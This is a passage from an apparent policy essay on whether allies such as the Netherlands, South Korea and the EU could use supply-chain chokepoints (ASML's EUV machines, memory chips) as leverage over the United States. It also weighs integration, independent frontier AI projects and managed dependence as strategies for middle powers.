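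None of the former American officials said that fear of Dutch retaliation had delayed tougher rules. The Biden administration held back mainly because it was committed to its alliances, and that commitment would not bind a president who valued them less. This was one negotiation about sales to China, so it can't show how the Dutch would act if they lost access to American AI. It does show that the Netherlands having a vital company wasn't enough by itself to make Washington cautious.

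Dylan concludes that a country needs something the stronger power can't easily replace. Withholding it must hurt the stronger power more than the country itself, and the country must be able to survive retaliation. The Netherlands meets the first of these conditions better than the second and third. ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU, so stopping its sales would hurt many European companies.

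Using the threat could also weaken it. guywj, in *The Limits of Leverage*, argues that a cutoff encourages customers to find substitutes and damages the company behind the chokepoint. China offers some evidence of substitution. ORF Middle East's *ASML Bottleneck* cites a December 2025 Reuters report that China had developed a prototype EUV machine, though it was not yet commercially viable.

A ban on new EUV machines would hurt the United States slowly, because chipmakers could keep using the machines they already had. Withdrawing ASML's engineers would hurt it sooner. Either step would also hurt TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the chips that Europe wants to buy.

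Withholding memory would be the fastest way for an ally to put pressure on the United States, because every new AI chip needs it. But South Korea, home of Samsung and SK Hynix, has some of the strongest reasons not to do so, since it relies on American troops and is trying to avoid higher tariffs. Japanese and European companies supply wafers and other materials, and any country that withheld them would face similar risks.

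### Leicht's coercion shield

Leicht proposes combining these threats into a "coercion shield" for a joint frontier project. If Washington stopped selling the project chips, its members would restrict supplies of EUV machines and raw materials, and of memory if South Korea joined. The threat would also give Nvidia, which depends on those supplies, a reason to lobby for the project.

Washington would only have to keep allowing chip sales, and Leicht expects it to tolerate a project it thinks will fail. That tolerance could weaken as the project improved and American intelligence agencies began to worry about it.

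The shield would also use up leverage that allies might want for other purposes. Judith Dada suggests pooling similar strengths to secure access to American frontier models, in an outline that guywj describes in *The Future's Not Set*. A coalition could threaten Washington over both chips and models, but it would probably have to decide which mattered more. Leicht acknowledges that the project would put all of the members' AI assets into one bet.

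Brookings says Washington could retaliate with license conditions on advanced chips, stricter terms in cloud contracts, pressure through security relationships, or action under Section 232, the national security law the United States has used for tariffs. Brookings therefore advises allies to present their role in the supply chain as a reason for restraint on both sides, not as a threat.

The United States could find it easier to buy off one member than to fight the whole coalition. Leicht imagines it offering Britain large data center investments and a broad exemption from export controls. Britain might accept, or might decline to join the coalition at all. Leicht also doubts that Japan or South Korea would reliably take part, and suggests starting with the EU, Canada and Australia. This group would include ASML but not the Korean memory makers.

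To discourage members from leaving, Leicht would have them commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start, with no easy way to take them back. That would be weak protection if Washington threatened a member's defense.

### Three views of what allies should do

American supporters of integration want allies to build within a system the United States leads. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that this would spread the cost of competing with China and discourage other countries from making separate arrangements with Beijing. They think it would also serve most allies, because those countries need American technology and capital. An article in War on the Rocks describes the benefit to Washington more bluntly, as "capital plus compliance" that brings a partner's technology into line with American security preferences.

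The view that pooling strengthens the coalition makes most sense if China is the main danger and the United States shares what the coalition produces. Allies could then accept unequal control in return for better models and a stronger common position. That arrangement gives them little protection if the danger comes from the United States, as Japan and South Korea found in June 2026 despite belonging to Pax Silica.

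Supporters of independence say only joint frontier capacity can protect middle powers. Abecassis and colleagues argue that without it, these countries must choose between depending on foreign models and being weakened by using them too little. A national champion that remains behind the frontier would not solve this problem.

This argument is strongest if the best models are far more useful than older ones and the US government may withhold them for years. But even the independent project would start with American chips, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge. They warn that a foreign government could also cut off rented compute. Their plan could end dependence on American models fairly soon, but dependence on American hardware would last much longer.

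Leicht, who estimated that independence would cost $500 billion, doubts that governments will spend that much and considers managed dependence more realistic for now. Allies would negotiate access, attract American investment and become useful enough to give Washington reasons to keep supplying them. The four approaches in Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) also include specializing in part of the supply chain and aligning with an AI superpower.

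Brookings proposes a more independent version called modular sovereignty, in which countries would pool large training runs and computing infrastructure but keep control of how they used the resulting models. They would focus on systems such as power grids, railways and hospitals, where the operator's nationality can matter more than the price.

Managed dependence is the best bargain if cutoffs are rare and short, because allies would get the best models most of the time and a fallback would be cheap. A machine like LUMI-AI could run open models for some essential services during a dispute, and it costs less than a thousandth as much as Leicht's project.
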